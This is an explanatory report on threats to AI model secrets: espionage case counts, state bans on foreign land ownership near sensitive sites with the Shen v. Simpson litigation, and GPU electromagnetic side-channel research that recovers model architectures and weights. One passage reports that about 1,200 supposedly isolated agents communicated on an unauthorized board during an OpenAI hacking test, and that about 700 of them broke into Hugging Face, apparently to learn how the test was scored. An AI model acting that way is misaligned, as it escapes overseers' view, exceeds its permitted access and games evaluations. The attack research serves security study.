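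Complete model weights have also leaked. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### What the case counts show

AI thefts are too few to support any statistics, so it helps to look at espionage more generally. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has listed 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. Where it could identify the actor and the intent, 46 percent of the incidents involved cyber espionage. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49 percent, private Chinese citizens carried out another 41 percent, and the remaining 10 percent involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans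 whom Chinese officials had recruited. Of the incidents, 54 percent were attempts to get commercial technology.

CSIS calls hacking China's preferred mode of espionage, and hacking's 46 percent share of the incidents on its list probably understates how much hackers take. An engineer who took files from one employer gets the same single entry as the 2021 attack on Microsoft's email software, in which Chinese hackers stole data from more than 30,000 organizations. Another single entry covers a Chinese military unit that had hacked 115 American victims since 2006. If CSIS had counted victims instead of incidents, hacking victims would have far outnumbered all others.

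Most of the other entries are about employees, researchers and officials with access, along with some attempts at political influence. In one case close to the subject of compute facilities, Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer who had worked at Broadcom for over twenty years, took secrets about chips used in large data centers shortly before starting a job at a Chinese startup. He received eight months in prison.

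CSIS's introduction lists buying property next to a military or research facility among China's "unconventional approaches", but no entry in its main list describes such a purchase. The closest entries to someone watching or listening from outside are the 2023 spy balloon and a 2018 warning that China and Russia were eavesdropping on President Trump's calls from an unsecured phone. Neither the balloon nor the eavesdropping depended on owning land nearby.

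The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, sees similar main dangers but ranks them differently. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) covers both hacking and theft by employees, and calls insiders "the most damaging vector". This is a judgment about harm, so it can be true even if hackers cause more incidents. One of its examples is Xiaorong You, a Coca-Cola engineer who had access to formulas for can coatings that several companies had spent about $120 million developing. She photographed a computer screen to get around the security software, then took a job at a second company partly to steal from it as well.

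ITIF also describes a physical theft by an outsider. In 2004, an employee of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, went into a trade show in the middle of the night, took the cover off another company's networking device and photographed the circuits. He needed to reach the device itself, so a view of the building would not have helped him.

These figures depend heavily on what is counted. The Cato Institute (2021) tallied spies identified in the United States from 1990 to 2019 and found that the government was the victim in 83.3 percent of cases and companies in 16.3 percent. Cato included spies for any country but only people living in the United States, so its count presumably leaves out most of the hackers who break into companies from abroad. Neither count was designed to compare neighbors with other spies, so at most they show that hackers and insiders appear often and neighbors almost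 never do.

### Why a spy would rather work from home

A government that can hack has good reasons to prefer hacking to spying from nearby. RAND argues that states build up tools and teams and reuse them, so each further attack costs far less. It therefore considers it misleading to estimate a state's costs as if each attack started from scratch, as security analysts often do when they count, for example, $500,000 to find or buy a flaw in a web browser. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A house beside a data center, by contrast, is useful against that data center and perhaps a few others nearby.

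Hackers can also fail and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to break into a company over the internet has a 5 percent chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a good defender learns from each one. But a team that guards catch at the fence with a suspicious antenna will probably not get a second try.

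The hackers themselves are usually safe as well. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but such charges are little threat to hackers unless they leave China. ITIF gives the example of Xu Zewei, who worked for a Shanghai company while taking instructions from Chinese state security. Italy arrested him in July 2025 at the request of the United States. By comparison, Qilin Wu went to prison for six months for photographing Whiteman Air Force Base from outside.

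Companies like the one that employed Xu also make hacking easier to deny. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010, hackers broke into Google and several dozen other companies. Investigators traced them to a Shanghai university and a vocational school. A government can say it knew nothing about what some students did. It would have more trouble explaining an antenna on a building owned by one of its agencies, although it can hide its ownership behind companies, as some suspect happened with the trailer park near Whiteman.

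A lower risk of arrest is a weaker argument for using insiders. Ding, Kim and You all ended up in court, and Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to recruit aviation experts, was extradited to the United States and convicted in 2021. A neighbor who only listens may be safer than any of them, because it is legal to own a building and look out of its windows. Insiders are attractive for their access. An engineer can choose the most important documents, take them whole and explain them to the buyer, whereas someone outside with a microphone gets only what people happen to say near the window.

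### How experts rated the routes in 2024

RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each of the 38 attack methods was for each of its five classes of attacker. A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation could succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The experts also had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to proceed given the costs and risks, so the scores partly reflect the danger of arrest.

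The experts mostly agreed about network attacks, such as exploiting flaws in software or stealing passwords. They disagreed much more about human intelligence, physical break-ins, supply chains and eavesdropping. Side-channel attacks were among the methods they disagreed about most. They also agreed more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 (probably infeasible) for all three weaker classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two state classes.

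The experts disagreed less about insiders. They differed over particular ways of recruiting or planting people, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve a lot of effort. RAND's security levels, which it based on the ratings, roughly indicate how physical attacks scored. Guards appear at SL2, and defenses against eavesdropping only at SL4, where the attacker is a state.

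This supports the view that most companies should worry about hackers and insiders first, but it is weaker support for applying that view to a facility that a foreign intelligence service badly wants to get into. The experts disagreed about that case, and averaging their scattered opinions can make them look more certain than they were. The line between physical and remote attacks is also less clear than the categories imply. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, so someone who gets inside for a minute may be able to carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

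Since 2024, RAND has extended its work to algorithmic insights. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2026 rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The study particularly emphasizes weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures. An employee whom no spy has recruited can still give away an insight by accident in a conference talk or a casual conversation. This strengthens the case for worrying about people as well as networks.

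### AI agents and the price of hacking

AI systems can also now do much of a hacker's work. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

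The Hugging Face attack involved no foreign government and did not target a heavily guarded compute facility, but it is relevant because hundreds of AI agents took part without anyone hiring, training or housing them. RAND's top class of attacker has a thousand people working for several years, and such operations are rare partly because few governments can assemble that many people. Anyone who can run enough copies of a capable model may be able to attempt attacks that used to require a large team.

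Criminals and spies have begun using AI agents to hack. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using these agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

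For a poorly defended company, this is a strong reason to spend the next dollar on its network. The British findings are more reassuring for a facility that already follows good practice, since it should be able to stop most of the attacks that became easier. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason for caution, because agents may get better at finding new ways in. Feith also points out that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, remote attacks on the best-protected sites could become harder. Spies would then have more reason to come close, as in the Nearest Neighbor attack, in which hackers got into their target through a nearby building's Wi-Fi.

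AI could make physical spying cheaper too. A microphone across the road may record thousands of hours of conversation, and an AI model can search them for the few minutes that matter. But someone still has to install and maintain the microphone, which AI agents cannot yet do from another country.

### From the record to land rules

If hackers, insiders and distillation account for nearly all known losses, then a rule about who owns neighboring land does not address the main causes. On this view, the rule mostly signals to voters and to Beijing that the government takes Chinese espionage seriously. This conclusion extrapolates from work by CSIS, ITIF and RAND, which examines how secrets get stolen, not whether land laws work. Feith accepts much of the same evidence but still wants stronger powers over land near sensitive sites. Even if the threat from nearby land is smaller, the rule may be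 more than a signal, because a rule that imposes little burden can be worth having against a small risk. Whether land rules reduce that risk at all depends on how they work in practice.

### Thefts that nobody records

The main objection to this argument is that it relies on discovered cases. Passive listening leaves the victim nothing to find, so the lists of known cases would look much the same whether it was rare or common.

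Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, which gives this objection some support. But the same secrecy covers hacking. The security firm FireEye counted 60 break-ins by Chinese state-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016, after China and the United States agreed to stop commercial cyber theft. According to ITIF, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at the time that the hackers might just have become stealthier. Later indictments showed that state-backed hacking had continued.

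Known insiders are a biased sample too. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google took 19 months to find the first uploads. A trained agent who didn't pitch a startup in public would probably have gone undetected for longer. The undetected cases therefore include hackers and insiders as well as people spying from nearby, and counting them all would not necessarily change the ranking.

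The lack of known cases of spying from near compute facilities is better evidence against some kinds of spying than others, because some are more likely to become public. Suppose there had been 100 operations in which someone nearby only listened, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 90 percent, so not hearing of any would tell us almost nothing. If there had been 100 operations with planted devices or fake cell towers, each with a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be less than 1 percent. These probabilities are invented, and governments may hide what they find, but planted devices and fake towers are still more likely to be exposed than listening alone, because someone can find them.

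The objection that the record is incomplete matters less for model weights, which are too large to leak through a slow hidden channel. A thief has to go through the network, an insider or the equipment itself. The objection is much stronger for algorithmic insights and encryption keys, and for those the claim that hackers and insiders matter far more remains unproven.

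## The case that foreign land bans are overbroad and discriminate

Critics of state land bans can accept that a hostile neighbor might be dangerous and still object to how the bans work. They complain that the bans cover homes and land far from any sensitive site, that they treat nationality or a permanent home abroad as a sign of danger, and that they lead sellers, agents and lenders to turn away Chinese Americans whom the law does not cover. Anyone can check a ban's reach by reading the statute, but it is much harder to find out how often someone loses a house because a seller misunderstood the law.

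### Who may not buy land in Florida

Florida's Senate Bill 264 (SB 264) took effect in July 2023. Governor Ron DeSantis promoted it as a defense against the Chinese Communist Party, but it covers seven "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and Syria. The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Conveyances by or to Particular Entities* (2026), is much harsher on buyers tied to China than on those tied to the other six.

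| | China | The other six countries |
|---|---|---|
| What covered buyers may not acquire | Any real estate in Florida | Farmland, and any real estate within 10 miles of a military installation or critical infrastructure |
| Exception for a home | One home on up to two acres, more than five miles from any military installation, for a person with a non-tourist visa or asylum | The same exception inside the 10-mile zones |
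| Crime for the buyer | Third-degree felony | Second-degree misdemeanor |
| Crime for a seller who knows | First-degree misdemeanor | Second-degree misdemeanor |

The state can also go to court to take the property.

For each country, the covered buyers include the government and its officials, members of political parties, and companies based there and their subsidiaries. They also include anyone domiciled there who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder). A person's domicile is their permanent home, which may not be where they currently live. A Chinese citizen whose permanent home is in Florida can therefore buy land freely, unless they fall into another covered category.

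Covered owners who bought before July 2023 may keep their property but generally have to register it, and the state can fine them $1,000 for each day they are late. Anyone who buys real estate in Florida, including American citizens, must sign an affidavit under penalty of perjury stating that the purchase complies with the law.

A military installation can be as small as 10 acres. Critical infrastructure includes power plants, refineries, airports, seaports and sewage works if they have fences or guards to keep people out, but it does not include data centers.

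### Land far from any base

A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, and one with a 10-mile radius covers about 314. The ACLU, which helped challenge the law, says on its *Shen v. Simpson* page that Florida has more than 20 military installations, many of them within five miles of the centers of cities such as Orlando, Miami and Tallahassee. The exception for a home may be of little use to someone who works downtown and wants to live nearby.

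Florida bars Chinese companies from buying property regardless of its distance from a military base, so a Chinese company cannot buy a shop in a town 50 miles from the nearest one.

Eads said some electronic collection works from 30 to 50 miles away, and circles that large around 20 bases could cover much of Florida. Supporters could cite that range to defend the statewide ban, but it is inconsistent with the ban's exception, which lets the same people buy a house six miles from a base. They can also buy a house next to a power plant, because the exception's five-mile limit applies only to military installations. The overbreadth complaint is therefore strong against a statewide ban but much weaker against a zone right around a base.

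### The alien land laws and Terrace v. Thompson

In the early twentieth century, Washington, California and other states passed "alien land laws" aimed at Asian immigrants, barring them from owning land. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Florida Alien Land Law Under Rational Basis Review* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces such bans to English feudal law, under which a foreigner had to pledge loyalty to the Crown to acquire land.

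Washington's law generally barred noncitizens from owning land unless they had declared in good faith that they intended to become citizens. The law didn't name a race, but federal law at the time let only white people and people of African birth or descent become citizens, so Asian immigrants could not make that declaration.

In *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), the Supreme Court upheld the Washington law in a challenge by a married couple who wanted to transfer land to a Japanese immigrant. It held that a state could deny land to noncitizens if its reasons were not arbitrary, and that Washington could reasonably rely on Congress's distinction between people who could become citizens and those who could not. The Court upheld a similar California law the same year.

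These laws also hurt citizens. California tried to take land from Fred Oyama, who was born in the United States, because it presumed his ownership was invalid based on his father's ancestry, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 1948. Congress removed the racial bars to citizenship in 1952, and states gradually repealed their land laws, stopped enforcing them or lost in their own courts. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that courts must look closely at state laws that treat noncitizens worse than citizens, but it never overruled *Terrace*.

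Critics say Florida uses the same method, a neutral-sounding category that again covers mostly Asian immigrants. One important difference is that a Chinese immigrant today can leave Florida's category by settling permanently in the state or by getting a green card or citizenship, while Japanese and Chinese immigrants in 1923 had no way to leave theirs.

### Shen v. Simpson

In May 2023, four Chinese citizens living in Florida and a real estate brokerage sued to stop SB 264. They argued that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and the federal Fair Housing Act, was too vague, and conflicted with federal law, which overrides state law. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law during the case.

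A district judge refused that August. In February 2024, a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit temporarily blocked enforcement against two of the plaintiffs because it thought the purchase ban probably conflicted with federal law on foreign investment. On November 4, 2025, a different panel ruled two to one for the state.

Judge Luck (2025), writing for the majority in *Yifan Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, began with standing, the rule that only someone harmed by a law can challenge it. If no one has enforced the law yet, a challenger must intend to do something it arguably forbids. Luck found that none of the plaintiffs intended to make a purchase the ban covered.

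Yifan Shen had a work visa, had lived in Florida since 2019 and planned to apply for a green card, so Luck considered Florida her permanent home. He concluded the same about Zhiming Xu, an asylum seeker, and Yongxin Liu, who had a work visa and wanted to buy a vacation home. Shen and Xu had also signed their purchase contracts before the law took effect. Xinxi Wang, a student who had not said she intended to stay, was arguably still domiciled in China, but she already owned her home and had no definite plan to buy another. The brokerage named one client who was domiciled in China, and he had signed his contract in 2019.

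The court ruled against the plaintiffs but found that three of them were free to buy property. Its reading also narrowed the ban for other Chinese citizens who have temporary visas and intend to stay. But as the ACLU points out, a federal court cannot settle what a Florida statute means. The district judge had classified some of the same people as domiciled in China, and a buyer who relies on the wrong interpretation risks a felony conviction.

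The panel then turned to the registration and affidavit rules, which did affect Xinxi Wang and Liu. Equal protection cases often depend on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while under rational-basis review the law survives if the court can conceive of any reasonable basis for it. Florida had not tried to meet strict scrutiny.

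Luck gave two reasons for applying the easier test to the registration rule. First, if *Terrace* allows a state to deny noncitizens land altogether, the state can surely make them register it, and lower courts must follow *Terrace* until the Supreme Court overrules it. Second, even without *Terrace*, he wrote, strict scrutiny protects only noncitizens with green cards, whom Florida exempts. The state's concerns about espionage and Chinese purchases of farmland were enough to meet the easier test. The affidavit rule was simpler because every buyer has to sign one.

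The plaintiffs also argued that domicile in China is a stand-in for Chinese origin, since 99.9 percent of people domiciled in China are of Chinese origin. Luck rejected this mainly because they had given the district court no evidence for it. They produced United Nations figures on appeal, but that was too late, and the figures covered where people live, which is not always where they are domiciled. He also found too little evidence that the legislature meant to discriminate. The plaintiffs had relied on statements by the governor and one of the sponsors, but 126 legislators had voted for the bill.

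Judge Wilson dissented. He thought Liu's plan to buy a vacation home was enough for standing. He also doubted that people whose visas require them to leave could make Florida their permanent home, which would leave more people subject to the ban. On equal protection, he called for strict scrutiny. He argued that even if *Terrace* was still good law, it did not fit this case, because Washington State's law had followed a line drawn by Congress, while Florida had singled out people from China on its own.

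The majority answered that Florida had relied on a federal list of foreign adversaries. But that list identifies hostile governments and sets no rules about who may own a home. When Congress legislated about foreign purchases near sensitive sites, it exempted single homes from CFIUS's real estate reviews.

Wilson relied on that exemption in arguing that federal law overrides Florida's. CFIUS considers what a particular buyer intends and is able to do, how vulnerable the site is, and how much damage could result. It can also agree on safeguards with the buyer, whereas Florida bans whole categories of people. At the appeal hearing, the state's lawyers could not say how many square miles of Florida were more than five miles from a base. The federal exemption leaves a gap, since someone could listen from a house as easily as from a warehouse. A state might reasonably want to close that gap around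 a base, but closing it across all of Florida is much harder to justify.

Luck did not decide whether federal law overrides the purchase ban, because he had found that nobody in the case could challenge it. The ruling did not prevent other buyers from challenging the ban, but these plaintiffs dropped their case on December 30, 2025.

The June 2026 *Harvard Law Review* comment accuses the majority of treating precedent selectively. Luck strictly followed a 1923 decision because only the Supreme Court can overrule it, but read *Graham* as protecting only green-card holders, a limit the Supreme Court has never adopted. The comment adds that the Supreme Court gave undocumented children more protection in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) than Luck gave people with valid visas.

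The criticism of the green-card limit is strong, although two other appeals courts had adopted that limit and only one had rejected it. The criticism of this court for reviving *Terrace* is less convincing, because the Supreme Court had passed up several chances to overrule it. The comment's title also overstates the ruling. The panel refused to block the registration and affidavit rules at an early stage of the case, and did not decide whether the purchase ban was constitutional.

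### Texas and Arkansas

In 2025 Texas became the twenty-eighth state to restrict foreign investment in land, by the National Agricultural Law Center's count. Its Senate Bill 17 covers people domiciled in countries that the Director of National Intelligence considers a national security risk, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers some citizens of those countries who are domiciled elsewhere.

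Peng Wang, a Chinese divinity student who had lived in Texas for sixteen years, was among those who sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2025) dismissed the case in August because, as the state's attorney general had conceded, the challenged rules did not apply to the plaintiffs or anyone in a similar situation. An appeals court agreed in December. In *Wang v. Paxton*, Judge Oldham (2025) reasoned that Wang's student visa might force him to leave the United States but would not force him to go to China, where he had no plans to live.

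Three other Chinese citizens filed a second lawsuit, arguing that Texas had not shown any link between Chinese citizens' property and harm to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Faces Potential Class Action*, 2025). In November Judge Alan Albright dismissed two of the plaintiffs because they did not live in the United States (Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Survives Another Challenge*, 2025). Challengers in Texas have also lost because they had settled there. In December Albright paused the rest of the case to wait for the ruling on Peng Wang (Law360's *Huang et al v. Paxton*, 2025).

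The Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law* suggests that the difficulty of finding a plaintiff with standing may mean the laws are not yet affecting many purchases. That is possible, but a ban with criminal penalties also discourages people from making the firm plans that would give them standing, and many of the people it covers live abroad.

Challengers in Arkansas have done better, though not on grounds of discrimination. Two state laws from 2023 restrict foreign ownership of farmland and of businesses that mine cryptocurrency. The state investigated Jones Eagle, a crypto mine near DeWitt. Its controlling owner, Qimin "Jimmy" Chen, is a naturalized American citizen born in China, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Federal judge puts Arkansas foreign ownership restrictions on hold*. The state's agriculture secretary said the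 business's ownership suggested it "may have significant ties to China", according to The Daily Signal's *Arkansas to Appeal Ruling vs. Ban on Chinese Role in Crypto Mining*.

Judge Kristine Baker blocked Arkansas from enforcing the laws against the company in December 2024. She wrote that the laws interfered with private property and contracts, and that violating the farmland law could lead to prison (Agri-Pulse's *Arkansas blocked from enforcing laws on foreign land ownership*). Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders protested that the judge had blocked a law that had already worked, since Arkansas had used it to make Syngenta, a Chinese-owned seed company, give up 160 acres.

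A federal court also blocked the crypto mining law on April 29, 2025, in a suit by an industry association, according to the challengers' law firm (Kutak Rock, 2025). Judge Baker found that federal law probably overrode the rule on foreign ownership, but she did not rule on equal protection (OK Energy Today, *Judge rules against Arkansas' crypto mining law*, 2025). Civil rights groups have since made the equal protection argument in the Jones Eagle appeal (Cuison-Villazor and Goshorn, *Civil Rights Groups File Amicus Brief in 8th Circuit*, 2025), which the appeals court heard in January 2026 (KTLO, *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership*, 2026).

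### Buyers whom the law does not cover

A seller cannot see where a buyer is domiciled. Federal judges disagreed about domicile in Shen's case even with sworn statements in front of them. Sellers and agents notice a name, an accent or a passport, and in a busy market they can easily wait for another buyer. To be safe, some sellers will probably turn away people who have every right to buy.

Sellers and agents may overestimate their risk under SB 264. The law punishes sellers only if they know that a sale is illegal, and the agent who completes a sale is liable only with actual knowledge of a violation. The Fair Housing Act also forbids refusing to sell someone a home because of national origin. A seller who turns away a Chinese American for that reason may be breaking federal law, even though the state law they fear violating doesn't apply to the sale.

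The most specific evidence of such refusals comes from Jian Song, an owner of the brokerage in the Shen case. He swore that two mortgage lenders had responded to the ban by refusing loans to any Chinese citizen, and that one of his clients could not complete a purchase as a result. Luck later concluded that the ban did not prevent that purchase. If the lenders did what Song described, they would also have refused Chinese citizens with green cards, whom Florida exempts. But Song was suing the state and describing other companies' decisions, and his client was domiciled in China and not a Chinese American.

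The *Harvard Law Review* comment cites a second lawsuit, which the National Fair Housing Alliance filed in May 2024. The complaint alleges that one real estate firm turned away several prospective Chinese buyers out of fear of the law, lost more than 40 prospective clients and let two agents go because they had too little work. The comment also cites press reports of sellers and agents who avoided Asian clients. The Regulatory Review's *Legal Battle Looms Over Texas Property Restrictions* notes that some foreign companies have reportedly halted business ventures in Texas because of SB 17, but this is weak evidence of the law's effect on home buyers.

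This evidence makes it likely that some people lost a loan or a sale that the law allowed, but it does not show how often that happened or how many of those people were Americans. It is far too weak to support the comment's conclusion that SB 264 operates as broadly as a law against the entire Asian community.

Researchers could get a better answer by sending the same agents pairs of buyers who are alike except that one has a Chinese name. If agents refused the buyers with Chinese names more often in Florida than in a similar state without a ban, and the difference appeared after July 2023, the law would be the likely cause. Federal mortgage records, which include applicants' race and ethnicity, could provide another check.

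### What the states say in reply

States point out that citizens and green-card holders are exempt. Florida's domicile-based rule does exempt both groups, and the legislature added the green-card exemption while considering the bill. These exemptions are a good answer to the charge that the law itself bars Chinese Americans from buying homes. But a separate clause covers every member of the Chinese Communist Party and, as written, does not exempt those with green cards.

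Arkansas also investigated a business in the state controlled by Jimmy Chen, an American citizen. Officials may have had reasons beyond his birthplace, and an investigation is not a finding of guilt. Even so, the company had to go to court to protect itself from a law against foreign ownership.

Another reply is that domicile is not race. Nearly everyone domiciled in China is of Chinese origin, so the rule falls almost entirely on people of one origin. But most Chinese Americans are not domiciled in China, so the rule would be a poor choice for a legislature that simply wanted to keep people of Chinese descent from owning land. Both facts are relevant, but the appeals court never properly weighed them because the plaintiffs gave the trial judge no figures.

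Some legislators' remarks make the security explanation harder to accept. The *Harvard Law Review* comment reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Collins, described its targets as people who do not believe in the American dream, and that another legislator joked that the disappearance of Kmart was probably China's fault too. Neither remark is about spying. They are evidence of those two men's attitudes, but Luck was right that a sponsor's words are weak evidence of why everyone else voted for a bill.

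The strongest reply is based on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. A person whose home, savings and family are in China would find it hard to refuse, even if they had no loyalty to any government when they bought the land. Domicile is therefore a reasonable guide to how much pressure the Chinese government can put on a buyer.

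But it is only a rough guide, because the Chinese law applies to citizens, and a Chinese citizen with a green card has the same legal duty as one without. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai may also be open to pressure. The couple behind the trailer park at Whiteman lived in Canada, so a rule based on domicile in China would not have covered them as individuals. The duty to cooperate also matters only if there is something nearby worth spying on, so it does not explain why Florida needs to stop a Chinese company from buying a shop far from any base.

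The plaintiffs in the Shen case suggested limiting the law to foreign governments and their agents. States can fairly object that agents do not identify themselves and that a county clerk isn't equipped to find them. That is a reason to review purchases near sensitive sites case by case, as CFIUS does, even when there is no evidence against the buyer.

### The possible cost to counterintelligence

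Critics also argue that land bans make it harder to catch spies, because people who think the government regards them as suspects have less reason to call the FBI. Chinese intelligence officers often approach people with relatives, colleagues or business in China, and investigators depend on those people to report the approaches. The same people may also be the first to notice something odd, such as a colleague in California who is raising money for a startup in Beijing.

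The best support for this comes from a different policy, the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese espionage and technology theft. When the department ended it in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, who led the national security division, said the program had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. That concern carries more weight coming from the official in charge of such prosecutions than from a campaigner. But Olsen was talking about prosecutions, which frighten people more than an affidavit does, and he did not say how many tips the government had lost.

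None of the four claims in the Shen case concerned this harm, so the judges had no reason to weigh it against the security benefits that Florida claimed. It would be hard to measure anyway, because someone who decides not to report a suspicious approach leaves no record.

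## What can be learned from outside the fence

Whether to restrict who owns nearby land depends partly on what a neighbor could collect from there. Researchers have measured the radio signals that chips accidentally give off, and a listener a few meters away can learn something about an AI model from them. The longest-range of these attacks on AI models worked at about 6 meters, with one preliminary test beyond 10. The fence around a large compute facility may be hundreds of meters from the chips, and much of the technical disagreement about proximity is over what a capable government could collect from that distance.

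### Why chips leak

A changing electric current produces electromagnetic waves, and the currents in a computer chip change billions of times a second. The most regular changes come from clock signals, the steady pulses that keep the parts of a chip in step. A wire carrying a strong clock signal acts as a small, unintended radio transmitter.

On its own, a clock signal reveals little more than that the machine is on. It becomes useful to a spy when the chip's work changes the signal's strength, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of a steady wave to carry music. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, constantly reads and writes memory. This activity changes the strength of the signal, so a recording contains a rough trace of what the GPU is doing.

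In *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues tested six graphics cards with AMD and Nvidia chips. They could barely detect a signal from the processor's clock, but the memory clock was easy to pick up, in some cases from 6 meters away, the longest distance their office allowed. From there they could tell which of 50 websites someone had opened with up to 93.2 percent accuracy, compared with 2 percent for a random guess. A plaster wall removed at most a quarter of the signal's power, and a 15-centimeter concrete wall removed up to six-sevenths.

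Radio rules limit how strong a signal a device may emit at any one frequency. Manufacturers comply partly by varying the clock's frequency slightly, which spreads the energy over a wider band. This prevents interference with other equipment but doesn't remove the energy, and Zhan and colleagues used software to recombine it.

How fast a signal fades depends on how far from the source the listener is. Very close to a circuit, in the near field, most of the energy stays around the circuit and does not travel. A probe there picks up a strong, detailed signal, but moving it even a little way off loses most of the detail. In the far field, what remains is a wave that travels outward. Engineers often put the boundary at

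R = 2D² / λ

where D is the width of whatever is radiating and λ is the wavelength. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, a study of leakage from GPUs, applied this to a chip 2.5 centimeters wide and a wavelength of about 12 centimeters, and got a boundary of about 1 centimeter. They warn that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If a whole graphics card 30 centimeters long did so at half that wavelength, the boundary would be about 3 meters away.

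A wave in the far field spreads over a sphere with surface area 4πr² at distance r, so the power that an antenna of a given size receives falls with the square of the distance. At ten times the distance, it receives a hundredth of the power.

### ModelSpy and the shape of a model

*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper by Xiao, Feng and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes an attack called ModelSpy. It recovers a model's architecture (the number of layers, the kind of calculation each one does, and settings such as a layer's size) but not its weights. The antenna and radio receiver fit in a backpack.

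The researchers trained a neural network to recognize layers from the signals they produce. They trained it first on records of memory activity from their own GPUs, which are easy to collect and label, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings. They tested it on 260 architectures that were not in its training data, running on five models of Nvidia consumer card.

With the antenna 1 meter away, ModelSpy identified the correct layer type for 97.6 percent of the moments in a recording and got 94.0 percent of the settings right. The researchers then rebuilt four image-recognition networks from the recovered designs. Once trained on the same data as the originals, the copies performed within about one percentage point of them. A thief who recovered a frontier model's architecture this way would still have to pay for the training.

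The distance tests used one of the five cards. Accuracy in identifying layers was at least 86.7 percent at 5 meters but only 42.3 percent at 7, and the researchers put the working limit at 6 meters. In open space, received power falls by about half between 5 and 7 meters, so losing about half the signal was enough to make the attack fail. A dish-shaped antenna worked from more than 10 meters in a preliminary experiment, but the researchers give no accuracy figure for it.

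A concrete wall reduced ModelSpy's accuracy on settings only slightly, from 88.4 to 85.7 percent. A busy Wi-Fi router 1 meter from the target had a larger effect, cutting accuracy on layers from 97.1 to 88.4 percent. Accuracy also fell to an average of 70.5 percent when the attackers had trained their system on a card from a different generation than the victim's.

These results are a concern for a company that runs a valuable model on one machine beside a shared corridor. They are weaker evidence of risk to a compute facility, where a large model is spread over many GPUs that all radiate at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas might separate the signals, but they left that for future work. The hardware also differs. Consumer cards have separate memory chips on the circuit board, while data center GPUs such as Nvidia's H200 have memory in the same package as the processor,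 connected by much shorter wires. None of the experiments at a distance used such a GPU.

ModelSpy also has trouble with designs unlike those in its training data, so it is least reliable for new kinds of layers, which a rival would gain the most from learning about.

### Weights at one meter

Individual weights are much harder to recover than an architecture because changing a weight barely affects the signal, whereas a different layer changes the signal's pattern for as long as that layer runs.

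Horvath and colleagues began in the near field, placing a probe right above the chip of a small Nvidia computer, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a simple network. They then moved to the far field with a more realistic target, an RTX 4090 consumer card running a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights.

In the hardest test, the researchers placed the antenna 100 centimeters from the chip, behind glass. They fed the model 4,000 different inputs and recorded each one 500 times, which made 2 million recordings. The chip combined eight weights in each step, and the researchers assumed they already knew seven, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They ranked these values by how well each matched the recordings, and did this for one weight in each of three parts of the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and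 twelfth in the third.

Information about the weights reaches an antenna a meter away, which nobody had shown for a language model before. But even when given seven-eighths of the answer, the researchers identified only one of the three weights outright.

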